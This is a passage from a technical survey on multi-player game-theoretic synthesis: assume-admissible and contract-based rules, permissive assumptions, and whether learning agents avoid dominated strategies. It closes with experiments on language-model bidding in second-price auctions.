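With two players, the designer can make player 1's task easier by assuming that player 2 achieves its objective φ₂. Player 1 then needs a strategy that guarantees φ₂ → φ₁, so it has to achieve its own objective φ₁ only on plays where player 2 achieves φ₂. But player 1 can also satisfy this implication by preventing player 2 from achieving φ₂, much as the delivery robot could avoid its task by never leaving its bay.

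Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In their formal example, a system receives requests and has to grant each one in the next step. The hypothesis is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before the system has granted it. A system that never grants anything meets this specification, because after one request the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both make the hypothesis false.

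GR(1), a restricted class of specifications, prevents this trick. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Ignoring the first request breaks a guarantee to grant each request in the next step. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, no single step breaks the guarantee, and the system can again refuse forever.

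The flaw disappears if player 2 can force φ₂. All of player 2's admissible strategies then achieve φ₂, so player 1 cannot make the hypothesis false against any of them. Brenguier and colleagues proved that in this case, if winning under the hypothesis is possible, the assume-admissible rule also has a solution.

### Assume-guarantee synthesis

Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed assume-guarantee synthesis in 2007 to keep the implication without its flaw. In the version for any number of players, it asks for one strategy per player such that

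1. the play satisfies every objective if all players follow their strategies, and
2. each player's strategy guarantees that this player wins whenever all the others win, even if the others have abandoned their own strategies.

Clause 1 excludes solutions in which a player succeeds only by spoiling the others' objectives. A stricter version of clause 2 requires each player to win whenever at least one other player wins. With two players, the two versions are the same.

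In two-player games, the solutions correspond to secure equilibria. These are Nash equilibria between players who care first about achieving their own objectives and second about making the other fail. If player 2 departs from the plan and player 1 loses as a result, clause 2 ensures that player 2 loses too. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the pair of strategies works as an enforceable contract. Keeping left in the corridor is such a contract, because the two robots either both get past or both collide.

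### Rational synthesis

Rational synthesis treats player 1 as the system and the other players as its environment. It assumes that once player 1 has fixed its strategy, the others settle on a stable combination of strategies. This can be a Nash equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history, even those the strategies would not produce) or a combination of dominant strategies.

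In the cooperative form, the designer looks for a strategy for player 1 and a stable combination of strategies for the others that together achieve player 1's objective. The designer proposes that combination, and the others have no reason to leave it. In the non-cooperative form, at least one stable combination must exist, and player 1 must achieve its objective under all of them. This form is more robust because the other players can choose among the stable combinations themselves, but they still have to choose the same one unless the combinations consist of dominant strategies.

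### Two tasks and one scheduler

Brenguier and colleagues compare the rules on a small scheduling problem. An environment requests two tasks, written r₁ and r₂, and a scheduler runs them, written q₁ and q₂. They take turns forever: the environment chooses its requests in one round, and the scheduler decides what to run in the next. Their objectives are

φ_Sched = G(r₁ → (X q₁ ∨ XXX q₁)) ∧ G(r₂ → XXX q₂) ∧ G ¬(q₁ ∧ q₂)

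φ_Env = G(r₁ → X(¬r₁ W q₁)) ∧ G(r₂ → X(¬r₂ W q₂)) ∧ GF r₁ ∧ GF r₂

The operator W is a weaker "until", which also holds if the awaited event never happens. The scheduler must run task 1 one or three rounds after a request, at its next turn or the one after. It must run task 2 exactly three rounds after a request, and it must never run both tasks at once. The environment must not repeat a request before the scheduler has run the task, and it must request each task infinitely often.

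Neither the scheduler nor the environment can force a win. The scheduler can make the environment fail by never running anything, for the same reason as in Bloem and colleagues' example. The environment can make the scheduler fail by requesting both tasks at every turn, because the scheduler then has to run task 2 every time from its second turn on, which leaves no turn for later requests for task 1.

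Now suppose the two sides agree on the following sequence and repeat it forever.

| Round | Who moves | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | environment | request task 1 |
| 2 | scheduler | run task 1 |
| 3 | environment | request task 2 |
| 4 | scheduler | run nothing |
| 5 | environment | request nothing |
| 6 | scheduler | run task 2 |

If either side departs from this sequence, the scheduler never runs anything again and the environment requests both tasks at every turn.

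The agreed sequence satisfies both objectives. If the environment departs from it, the scheduler's refusal makes φ_Env false, so φ_Env → φ_Sched still holds. The same argument works with the roles exchanged. The pair of strategies therefore solves cooperative synthesis, assume-guarantee synthesis and cooperative rational synthesis. The scheduler's strategy also wins under the hypothesis φ_Env, and it solves non-cooperative rational synthesis because the environment can then meet its objective only by following the sequence exactly.

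Suppose, though, that the environment is a device driver and the scheduler is part of an operating system's kernel. If the driver asks for task 2 one turn later than planned, it violates neither specification, but the kernel responds by never running a task again. Brenguier and colleagues remark that such a pair of strategies makes little sense here, although the two objectives are natural for a driver and a kernel. The rival rules also accept more sensible pairs, but they do not rank them higher, so an algorithm may return the pair with the threats.

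The assume-admissible rule starts from what the driver is trying to do. Neither side can force a win but both can succeed together, so any driver strategy that breaks φ_Env by its own moves is dominated. The driver's admissible strategies are those that never repeat a request too early and always make a new request at some point after the scheduler has run the task. The following scheduler wins against all of them:

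- If the driver requested both tasks one round ago, run task 1.
- If a request from three rounds ago is still waiting, run that task.

The paper does not spell out why this works, but the argument is short. The scheduler could fail only if requests for both tasks had been waiting for three rounds. The driver would have made both requests in the same round, but the scheduler would then have run task 1 in the next round, so that request would no longer be waiting. No older request could have delayed this, because an admissible driver does not request a task again while an earlier request for it is still waiting.

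This driver can make its requests early or late, and many other schedulers would also work. The driver has no dominant strategy, so a theory that requires one would give no solution here. If two strategies for the driver differ only in that one waits an extra turn before the next request, one scheduler can react to the difference so that only the first succeeds, and another so that only the second does. Neither strategy is therefore dominant.

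### Which rules imply which

One rule implies another if every game that has a solution under the first also has one under the second, though the solutions may differ.

| If this rule has a solution | These also have one | These may have none |
|---|---|---|
| Every player wins against everyone | all the other rules | |
| Assume-admissible | cooperative synthesis; assume-guarantee with two players | winning against everyone; assume-guarantee with three or more players |
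| Assume-guarantee | cooperative synthesis | winning against everyone; assume-admissible |
| Cooperative synthesis | cooperative rational synthesis with Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria | assume-admissible; assume-guarantee |
| Rational synthesis | | cooperative synthesis |

With two players, adding threats turns an assume-admissible solution into an assume-guarantee solution. If a player makes a move that lowers its own value, it can no longer force a win, and in a turn-based game the other player can then force it to lose. Under the new strategies, the other player does so. A player that departs from the plan therefore either loses or is still playing as some admissible strategy would, and the other player's strategy already wins against admissible strategies.

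The main text of the 2015 paper states this implication without limiting the number of players, but the appendix proves it only for two players and gives a counterexample with three. Its third player has an objective but no moves. The other two can reach a state where they both win and the third loses, but only if at least one of them plays a dominated strategy. The assume-admissible rule therefore excludes that state, but assume-guarantee synthesis does not, because clause 2 covers every play on which the other two win.

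The stricter assume-guarantee rule also has a problem with players that have no real aim. If one player's objective is true on every play, as a designer might choose for the weather, then every other player always has at least one co-player who wins, and so has to win against all possible behaviour.

Cooperative rational synthesis, by contrast, is a weak requirement. It has a solution whenever some play satisfies all the objectives. The players can agree to follow that play and, if anyone deviates, switch to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the remaining game, which always exists in these games. There can be a solution even when another player cannot win, because only player 1's objective has to be satisfied.

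With two players, the assume-admissible rule solves fewer games than the contract-based rules. Its advantage in the scheduler example was that it did not require the driver and the kernel to settle on one exact plan. Later work on contracts has tried to remove that requirement.

### Contracts that leave room to choose

A contract need not prescribe a single sequence of moves. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute what a system with objective Φ must ask of its environment in a two-player turn-based game. They want the assumption to be

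- sufficient: if the environment keeps to it, the system can achieve Φ from every state where the two could achieve it together
- implementable: the environment can keep to it whatever the system does, as with Brenguier's ensurable assumptions
- permissive: every play that satisfies Φ also satisfies the assumption.

Permissiveness matters when two teams each compute an assumption about the other's component. In one of the paper's games, the system's objective is that the play eventually stays within two states, v₁ and v₂, and the environment's objective is that it eventually stays in v₁ alone. It would be enough for the system to assume that if the play keeps visiting v₁, the environment keeps taking a certain edge out of it. But this assumption rules out staying in v₁ forever, which would satisfy both objectives, so the teams would wrongly conclude that their objectives conflict. A permissive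 assumption, under which the environment eventually stops using a different edge, allows both objectives to be met.

The algorithm builds such assumptions from a few kinds of restriction on the environment's moves. In the hospital example, the cleaner must never make an unsafe move, such as locking the dispensary cabinet, and may make a co-live move, such as blocking the lift, only finitely often. A live group is a set of moves from which the cleaner must keep choosing. For example, if it keeps arriving at a junction with two doors, it must open one or the other infinitely often. For more complicated objectives, a live group may apply only if the play keeps visiting certain other states.

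For a parity game with n states, the computation takes time proportional to at most n⁴. An older method by Chatterjee and colleagues looks for minimal assumptions, which is NP-hard. Anand and colleagues' prototype was faster than existing tools and produced better assumptions on benchmarks from a yearly synthesis competition. They also tried it on a standard problem in which an arbiter serves two clients and can succeed only if the clients restrict their behaviour. The computed restrictions resembled those that engineers usually write by hand, but were looser.

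Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, turns these one-sided assumptions into contracts between several players. Each player p with objective Φₚ receives a new specification

Ψₚ ∧ (Ψ₋ₚ → Φₚ),

where Ψₚ restricts p's own moves and Ψ₋ₚ collects the restrictions on everyone else. A negotiation algorithm recomputes the restrictions until every player can meet its new specification alone, whatever the others do. All the original objectives then hold if every player keeps its part, and each can choose any strategy that does so.

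In the thesis's rational version, Ψₚ contains only restrictions that p needs for its own objective, so any help to the others is accidental. The formula then has the same shape as the objective Ωᵢ in assume-admissible synthesis, though this comparison is not in the thesis. In the cooperative version, a player may also have to help the others when it has no reason of its own to do so.

A hospital version of one of Nayak's games shows what the extra help achieves. A pharmacy robot needs a trolley to be at the hatch infinitely often. A ward robot needs the trolley, from some point on, to be only at the hatch or in the ward robot's storage bay. The ward robot decides where the trolley goes from the hatch, and it can succeed by leaving the trolley in the bay forever. Nayak shows that no rational contract exists for this game. The definitions imply that the assume-admissible rule has no solution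 either, because leaving the trolley in the bay is a winning strategy for the ward robot and therefore admissible.

A cooperative contract solves the problem by requiring the ward robot to keep bringing the trolley back from the bay. Both robots then achieve their goals, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. It is not a secure equilibrium, because the ward robot could make the pharmacy robot fail without failing itself.

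The cooperative algorithm always finishes in polynomial time and finds a contract whenever one exists. The rational algorithm is correct when it finishes, but it may run forever, as it does in the trolley game.

Nayak also applies the contracts to a robot arm that takes turns with a person to place blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. The robot does not know the person's own goal, which might be to form a diagonal. It adapts its plan to the person's moves as long as they fit the contract. When they do not, it asks for a specific change, such as removing a certain block. In simulations of a cooking game with a probabilistic model of the human player, the two players took turns making their own soups even when their recipes conflicted. The guarantee holds only if the person eventually follows the requests.

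### Contracts for agents that act at the same time

When agents move simultaneously, a permissive rule also has to cover probabilities. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, describe whole sets of randomised strategies that win almost surely in two-player concurrent games with safety, Büchi or co-Büchi objectives. (A co-Büchi objective requires the play eventually to stay within a given set of states.)

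Even if a useful move always has positive probability, an agent may eventually stop making it, because the probability could shrink too quickly. Suppose an agent makes a move with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. These probabilities add up to infinity, and with probability 1 the agent makes the move infinitely often. If the probabilities are 1/2ⁿ instead, they add up to 1, and with probability 1 the agent eventually stops making the move. The template for a live move therefore requires an infinite sum, and the template for a co-live move requires a finite one.

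In the running example, a robot must enter a green cell alone while another robot moves at the same time. It has to give both directions a positive probability, but the template leaves the exact split open, so the robot can watch the other one and adjust its probabilities without losing the guarantee. In 10,000 simulations against robots with various fixed probabilities, a robot that always tossed a fair coin generally took three steps to reach its goal, and the adaptive robot often took noticeably fewer.

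Another experiment measured how often templates for different objectives conflict. It used four games with at least 20 states, chosen from 171 turn-based games converted to concurrent ones, and added one to three random objectives to an existing one. Adding a single Büchi objective to another caused conflicts in at most 36 per cent of samples. Conflicts were more common with co-Büchi objectives and when more objectives were added. A conflict means that this method cannot solve the combined problem, though the problem may still be solvable. The tool was slower than its turn-based predecessor. All the objectives in this test belonged to the same player, so the figures do not measure how often two agents could agree on a contract.

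### Agents in a business process

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) combines a shared set of rules with the idea of best effort. It covers business processes in which autonomous agents, typically built on language models, make the decisions. A process specification Γ fixes which steps may follow which, and each agent has its own goal. The work is theoretical and has no experiments.

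An agent's strategy is best-effort relative to Γ and a set of peer strategies if no other strategy dominates it against those peer strategies in environments that obey Γ. Whether a strategy is best-effort therefore depends on what the agent can assume about its peers. In the paper's example, a traveller wants approval for an expense claim and can mark it as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims, while a manager approves or denies internal ones. Marking the claim as internal never succeeds if the peer set contains only managers who deny everything, but it may be worth doing if the set also contains managers who approve.

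The designer can let a central controller choose all the strategies, or state what each agent may assume about the others. The remaining option is to assume that everyone makes a best effort given that everyone else does the same. Writing Σᵢ for agent i's allowed strategies, this gives one equation per agent,

Σᵢ = BEᵢ(Gᵢ, Σ₋ᵢ),

where BEᵢ stands for the best-effort strategies for goal Gᵢ against the peers' allowed strategies Σ₋ᵢ. The equations have a single largest solution, which an algorithm finds by iterated elimination of dominated strategies. If De Giacomo and colleagues demand a guaranteed win in place of a best effort, the equations may have no solution or several, and more freedom for one agent can mean less for another.

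In their example, they conclude that under mutual best effort the traveller sends badly documented claims to the manager, because the handler would deny such claims instead of asking for a better version. This does not follow from the goals as written. The handler's goal allows either response to a bad claim, so both responses belong to winning strategies and neither is dominated. A traveller who knows only that the handler avoids dominated strategies cannot rule out being asked for a better version.

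The framework also includes guardrails, monitors that compare the history so far with each agent's allowed strategies. If none of agent i's allowed strategies fits the history, agent i is responsible for the breach, and its latest move caused it. Building a monitor can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formulas, but checking a history then takes time proportional to the history's length.

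### Enforcing a promise

A monitor can detect a forbidden act, such as the cleaner locking the cabinet, when it happens, but it cannot detect a broken promise to keep bringing the trolley back, because a robot that has not returned it yet might still do so. Bloem and colleagues make the same point about liveness properties in general. The hospital could add a deadline to make breaches detectable, but the contract would then also forbid harmless late returns.

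Assume-admissible synthesis does not need a monitor or a penalty to make the co-players comply, since avoiding dominated strategies serves their own objectives. For the same reason, it cannot guarantee that a ward robot will return the trolley if the robot achieves its objective either way. It also requires the hospital to know the ward robot's objective, whereas the hospital can compute a permissive assumption from its own robot's objective and the game graph alone. A contract is the better basis for a proof if the contractor keeps its robots' objectives secret but will sign an enforceable service agreement. If nobody can enforce an agreement but the robots' objectives are well known, the hospital has to rely on admissibility.

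## Whether reasoning or training leads agents away from dominated strategies

A hospital that assumes the contractor's robots will play only undominated strategies needs a reason to expect this. The robots might choose their moves by forecasting how the other robots will behave, or they might have learned from practice which moves work well. Neither method reliably leads to undominated play, and a small invented game shows why.

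The delivery robot can take the lift, which always delivers the medicine in time, or the corridor, which is always too slow. The cleaner has to wash the corridor without a collision. It can leave a gap at one side or block the whole width. The table gives the cleaner's payoff, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Cleaner's choice | Delivery robot takes the lift | Delivery robot takes the corridor |
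|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap | 1 | 1 |
| Block the corridor | 1 | 0 |

Leaving a gap weakly dominates blocking. For the delivery robot, the lift strictly dominates the corridor.

### Beliefs that rule nothing out

Economists usually call a player rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, but such a player can still play a dominated strategy. A cleaner that is certain the delivery robot will take the lift expects a payoff of 1 whether it blocks the corridor or leaves a gap, so blocking is a best response. If the cleaner assigns any positive probability p to the robot taking the corridor, its expected payoff from blocking falls to 1 − p, and it leaves a gap.

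More generally, in any finite game, a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability to every combination of the others' strategies. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, credit this result to Pearce. Here a strategy counts as dominated even if only a random mixture of other strategies dominates it. In a win/lose game this makes no difference to which pure strategies are admissible, by an argument that is not in the paper. A mixture that dominates σ must win with certainty wherever σ wins, so every strategy in the mixture wins there too. At least one of them also wins somewhere that σ loses, so it dominates σ by itself.

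A robot that maximises its expected payoff therefore avoids dominated strategies if it gives every possible behaviour a positive probability. It may play a dominated strategy if it forecasts from logged data and gives probability zero to any behaviour missing from the log.

### Assuming that the others are rational too

Now suppose the cleaner also reasons about the delivery robot, for which the corridor is a dominated choice. If the cleaner is convinced that the delivery robot avoids dominated strategies, it should give the corridor probability zero. But then blocking is as good as leaving a gap. The cleaner apparently has to treat the corridor as possible to be rational, yet rule it out to believe that the delivery robot is rational. Samuelson pointed out this conflict in 1992, and Brandenburger and colleagues took it as their starting point.

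Brandenburger and colleagues solve this by letting a player rank its hypotheses. The cleaner's primary hypothesis is that the delivery robot takes the lift, and its secondary hypothesis is that it takes the corridor. The cleaner compares its options under the primary hypothesis and uses the secondary one only to break ties. Both options are worth 1 under the primary hypothesis, and leaving a gap is better under the secondary one, so the cleaner leaves a gap. It treats the corridor as infinitely less likely than the lift, but still possible. In their terms, the cleaner "assumes" that the delivery robot is rational.

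The assume-admissible rule combines the same attitudes without using probabilities, since its second clause considers only admissible co-players and its first considers every behaviour.

A player may assume that the others are rational, that they assume the same of everyone else, and so on to higher levels. Brandenburger and colleagues proved that if players are rational and reason through m such levels, the strategies they can play are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of eliminating dominated strategies. The theorem requires a "complete" model, which contains every belief a player could have about the others' strategies and beliefs.

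In a model with fewer beliefs, players can reason consistently at every level and still reach an outcome that repeated elimination rules out. In one of the paper's games, they can reach (U, L), although repeated elimination leaves only (D, R). In a complete model that also meets a continuity condition, players cannot satisfy every level of reasoning at once, except in trivial games, because each new level can require another rank of likelihood and a player has only finitely many ranks.

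Later work loosened these requirements. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) replaced "assumption" with cautious belief and showed that common cautious belief yields repeated elimination in a suitably rich model. Halpern and Pass gave each player fallback beliefs. The player believes that the others reason to level k, but if that turns out to be false, it believes they reason to level k − 1, and so on down. Their version works even in finite models.

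The hospital doesn't need most of this, because the assume-admissible rule uses only the first round of elimination. The cleaner only has to give every strategy of the other agents some probability and choose the best strategy given those beliefs.

### Repeated elimination in games on graphs

A designer may still want to assume more, because one round of eliminating dominated strategies is sometimes not enough to prove what the designer needs. *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* gives a small example in which player 1 must avoid state q₂ and player 2 must avoid q₃. From q₀, player 1 can move to q₁ or to q₄, where it loses. From q₁, player 2 can return to q₀ or go on to q₂.

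The first round removes player 1's move to q₄, because moving to q₁ gives it a chance of succeeding. Player 2 is now certain to succeed if it always returns to q₀, but going on to q₂ could still make it lose, so the second round removes the move to q₂. Player 1 can be sure of avoiding q₂ only after this second round. Its guarantee therefore depends on player 2 knowing that player 1 avoids dominated strategies.

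Berwanger (2007), in *Admissibility in Infinite Games*, proved that repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies in turn-based games with omega-regular objectives stops after finitely many rounds and leaves every player at least one strategy. Neither is guaranteed in general when players have infinitely many strategies. No fixed tower of exponentials bounds the worst-case running time of his procedure for computing the remaining strategies. Brenguier and colleagues found a much faster procedure that recomputes the values 1, 0 and −1 after each round, counting only the strategies that remain. A history's value can rise from 0 to 1 when a co-player no longer has any reason to obstruct, or fall from 0 to −1 when a co-player no longer has any reason to help.

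For Muller objectives, deciding whether the surviving strategies can be combined so that chosen players win and others lose takes polynomial memory, about as much as the same question for Nash equilibria. The surviving strategies also contain no empty threats like the kernel's against the driver, because an admissible strategy stays admissible in every position it can reach.

Repeated elimination requires a strong assumption, common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. The hospital's proof would then depend on what the contractor's engineers think of the hospital's engineers. If the contractor merely suspects that the delivery robot has a bug, it has a good reason to give its cleaner a strategy that a later round would have removed.

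### When avoiding dominated strategies is unreasonable

In win/lose games, every dominated strategy is dominated by some admissible one, so a player loses nothing by insisting on admissibility. With as few as three possible payoffs, a dominated strategy may not be dominated by any admissible one. *Beyond admissibility* (Basset, Jecker and colleagues, 2018) shows this with the looping game that Pauly also used.

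In a hospital version, the cleaner can keep asking the delivery robot to open a locked ward, or give up and clean the hall. The cleaner gets 2 if the robot opens the ward, 1 for cleaning the hall, and 0 for asking forever. Under strategy sₖ, the cleaner asks k times and then gives up. As in Pauly's version, each sₖ₊₁ dominates sₖ.

The only strategy left is to ask forever. It is admissible because, for every k, it earns 2 while sₖ earns 1 against a delivery robot that opens the door only at request k + 1. But it does not dominate any sₖ, because it earns 0 while sₖ earns 1 against a delivery robot that never opens the door. The cleaner's only admissible strategy is therefore the only one that gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1. The gamble in Muvvala and colleagues' game was admissible for a similar reason, but the robot in that game also had an admissible strategy that kept the guarantee.

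Suppose a designer assumes that other agents play only admissible strategies, and the delivery robot has to get past the doorway, cannot open the ward, and can wait as long as necessary. Any sensible cleaner eventually gives up and moves out of the way, but the designer would predict that it stands there forever. If the hall were worth 0, as in a win/lose game, asking forever would dominate all other strategies and the prediction would be reasonable.

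Basset and colleagues, like Pauly, treat such a chain of improving strategies as a single way to behave. One chain lies below another if each of its strategies is below some strategy in the other, and a rational player follows a maximal chain. In the ward example, that chain is s₀, s₁, s₂, …. A designer who assumed that the cleaner uses some strategy in this chain could count on the doorway becoming free, but not by any particular time.

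Some games with numerical payoffs have no admissible strategy. In an example from *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games*, a player earns one point for each visit to a certain state, but only if the player eventually leaves, so one more visit before leaving is always better. Brenguier and colleagues proved that a player has an admissible strategy if, at every history, some strategy attains the player's best worst-case payoff and some strategy attains the best payoff the player could get with the others' help. The ward game meets this condition, so the condition does not ensure that admissible strategies are sensible.

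The assumption can still be useful when payoffs are numerical. In another game from the same paper, player 1 can guarantee a long-run average payoff of 1 against any co-player and 2 against an admissible one. From one position, the co-player can secure 2 for itself, and the only move that would hurt player 1 could leave the co-player with 0.

### Training removes strictly dominated strategies

Many robots do not reason about the game at all, because their makers train them. In a simple model of training, each player keeps a score for each of its strategies, which is the total payoff that the strategy would have earned so far. It then plays each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In continuous time this gives the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how types spread in a population. If xᵢ is the probability of strategy i, uᵢ its current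 payoff and ū the player's average payoff, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

Suppose strategy β always earns at least δ more than α, where δ > 0. The gap between their total scores then grows by at least δ per unit of time, and the ratio of α's probability to β's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt), so the probability of playing a strictly dominated strategy goes to zero. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) extended this result to a large family of learners that maximise their total score minus a penalty that keeps them from committing to a single strategy too soon. A player that learns this way stops playing its own strictly dominated strategies whatever the others do. If all the players learn this way, they also stop playing strategies that become strictly dominated once the first ones are eliminated.

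Whether training eliminates dominated strategies depends on details of the learning rule. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2018) surveys rules that fail to eliminate them, including a discrete-time replicator dynamic that multiplies each strategy's share by its payoff. Suppose strategy T earns 9 and 1 in alternate rounds, B earns 1 and 9, and M always earns 4.5. An even mixture of T and B always earns 5, so it strictly dominates M. But over two rounds the rule multiplies the shares of T and B by 9 and the share of M by 20.25 before rescaling, so M takes over. Smaller steps prevent this. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) cites a result of Hofbauer and Sandholm that strictly dominated strategies can survive under most dynamics not based on imitation.

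Even where the theorems hold, they support the assume-admissible rule only slightly. The rule assumes that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, but strict dominance rules out almost nothing in win/lose games. In the corridor game, the theorems show that the delivery robot will learn to take the lift, but not that the cleaner will learn to leave a gap.

### How a weakly dominated strategy survives training

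The replicator dynamics have an exact solution for the corridor game, which is not in the papers but follows directly from the equation above. In this solution, both robots start by choosing each option with probability 1/2.

The lift always earns the delivery robot 1 more than the corridor does, so the odds of corridor to lift fall as e^(−t), and the probability of the corridor is x(t) = 1/(1 + e^t). The cleaner gains from leaving a gap only when the delivery robot takes the corridor. The logarithm of its odds of leaving a gap rather than blocking therefore rises at the rate x(t), and its total rise is

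∫₀^∞ dt/(1 + e^t) = ln 2.

The odds that the cleaner leaves the corridor clear rise from 1:1 to at most 2:1, so its probability of blocking the corridor never falls below 1/3, however long training lasts. This is because the delivery robot learns to avoid the corridor before the cleaner has finished learning whether to block it.

A more competent partner makes this worse. If the delivery robot takes the corridor only 10 per cent of the time at the start, the same calculation gives a final blocking probability of about 47 per cent. The cleaner's results don't reveal the problem, because they become perfect as the collisions stop. But if the lift breaks down and the hospital sends the delivery robot through the corridor, relying on a proof that the cleaner will leave a gap, the two robots may well collide.

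Loginov found the same pattern in a model where agents copy others who are doing better. In one of the paper's games, two strategies earn the same payoff except against a third, which is strictly dominated. Once the third has died out, the other two coexist, even though one weakly dominates the other.

Blocking survives only if the delivery robot's use of the corridor becomes rare fast enough. If the robot always took the corridor with probability at least 1 per cent, the cleaner's odds of leaving a gap would double at least every 69 units of time, and blocking would die out. A contractor could arrange this by training the cleaner with partners that occasionally do something pointless.

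### Learning with momentum

Another remedy is to change the learning rule. In *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012) studied players that keep a running total of each strategy's payoffs, as before, but score the strategy by the running total of those totals. Payoffs then set the acceleration of the score instead of its speed, so a strategy that gains an early advantage keeps pulling ahead even after the payoffs become equal.

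They proved that under this rule, and under rules that add up payoffs three or more times, weakly dominated strategies die out. In the corridor game, the second-order rule makes the corridor rare even faster, with probability 1/(1 + e^(t²/2)). But the brief period of collisions now gives the cleaner's log-odds of leaving a gap a lasting speed of about 0.76 per unit of time, and the probability of blocking falls towards zero. (This figure, too, is a calculation from the definitions.)

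The theorem applies to finite games in continuous time. The player must start with a positive probability on every strategy and have little or no built-in drift towards any of them. The other players may learn in any way, as long as their behaviour changes continuously.

The result covers only one round of weak dominance. A strategy that becomes weakly dominated after another has disappeared can survive, because it may already have built up too much speed in its favour. Laraki and Mertikopoulos therefore obtain one round of elimination of weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated elimination of strictly dominated ones. Dekel and Fudenberg had argued in 1990 that this is the most one can expect from rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. The assume-admissible rule needs only one round, so this is the learning theorem that fits it best. However, the theorem's learning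 rule is unusual because it gives more weight to older payoffs, whereas learning models usually discount old experience.

### Slow learning from noisy feedback

The players in these models know what every strategy would have earned, but a trained robot usually observes only a noisy payoff for what it did. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, asked how fast agents can repeatedly eliminate strictly dominated strategies under these conditions.

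They illustrate the task with Akerlof's used-car market. Good, medium and bad cars are equally common and worth $1,000, $500 and $0 to buyers, who can't tell them apart. No buyer should pay more than the average, $500, so owners of good cars, who value them at $800, leave the market. The average then falls to $250, so owners of medium cars leave too, and only the bad cars remain. Each step depends on the previous one.

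A no-regret learner's average payoff is, in the long run, at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the same behaviour by the others. Wu and colleagues proved that a broad class of standard no-regret algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to finish the iterated elimination of dominated actions. Algorithms that meet the stricter standard of no swap regret have the same problem. This happens because an action that did well while others were still making mistakes keeps a high score long after they stop, and newer rewards have to outweigh that history before the next step can begin. Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Exp3-DH, gradually discounts old rewards and finishes in polynomially many rounds if all the agents use it.

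Forgetting early experience therefore speeds up the repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, whereas the momentum rule eliminates weakly dominated strategies by retaining that experience. The two results concern different settings and do not conflict, but a cleaner that discounted its early collisions would have even less reason to leave a gap. The assume-admissible rule needs only one round of elimination, so the exponential delay matters less for it than the loss of evidence.

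### From the theorems to trained robots

The learning theorems assume a finite list of strategies, each with its own score. In a game on a graph, even the ward robot with the trolley has infinitely many strategies. Engineers also can't use a training run to check whether the robot meets its objective of returning the trolley again and again, just as a monitor can't detect that it has broken a promise to do so. They have to train it on a substitute, such as a reward for each return. The robot then learns to avoid strategies that do badly on the substitute, which may not be the ones that are dominated for the original objective.

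Robots trained with neural networks use the same parameters to choose their moves in every situation, instead of keeping separate scores, so practice in one corridor changes their behaviour in another. This could help if a cleaning robot that learned to leave gaps in busy corridors also left them in empty ones. It could also undo something the robot had learned earlier, and the theorems don't cover either effect.

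Histories that never occur in training are the most serious gap, because weak dominance often depends on them. An admissible strategy has to respond well at every history that some behaviour of the co-players could produce, and a robot trained with a few well-behaved partners meets only a small fraction of these. At the rest, training didn't reward good moves over dominated ones, and tests with the same partners won't show which the robot would choose. The contractor would have to put the cleaner in these situations deliberately or, if the game graph is small enough, check its moves there with the local tests for admissibility. Agents built on language models rarely come with such a graph, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

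## Whether language-model agents play undominated strategies, and for which objectives

Which strategies are dominated depends on the player's objective, so an experimenter must know a language model's objective before testing whether it plays dominated strategies. Auctions are a good place to start because one kind has a best bid for anyone who only wants to make a profit.

### Truthful bids in an auction

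In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder. The table gives the bidder's profit from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $25 | Bid $30 | Bid $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $28 | 0 | $2 | $2 |
| $32 | 0 | 0 | −$2 |
| $40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding the true value never does worse than any other bid and sometimes does better, so it weakly dominates every other bid. It does not strictly dominate them, because if a rival bids high enough, both the true-value bid and the alternative lose and earn nothing. The auction therefore tests for weak dominance, the kind that matters for the assume-admissible rule.

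Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran these auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. Four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) bid too low, by averages of $0.50 to $5.30. In their written plans, they often proposed bidding a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o stated this intention in 60 to 68 per cent of its plans, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

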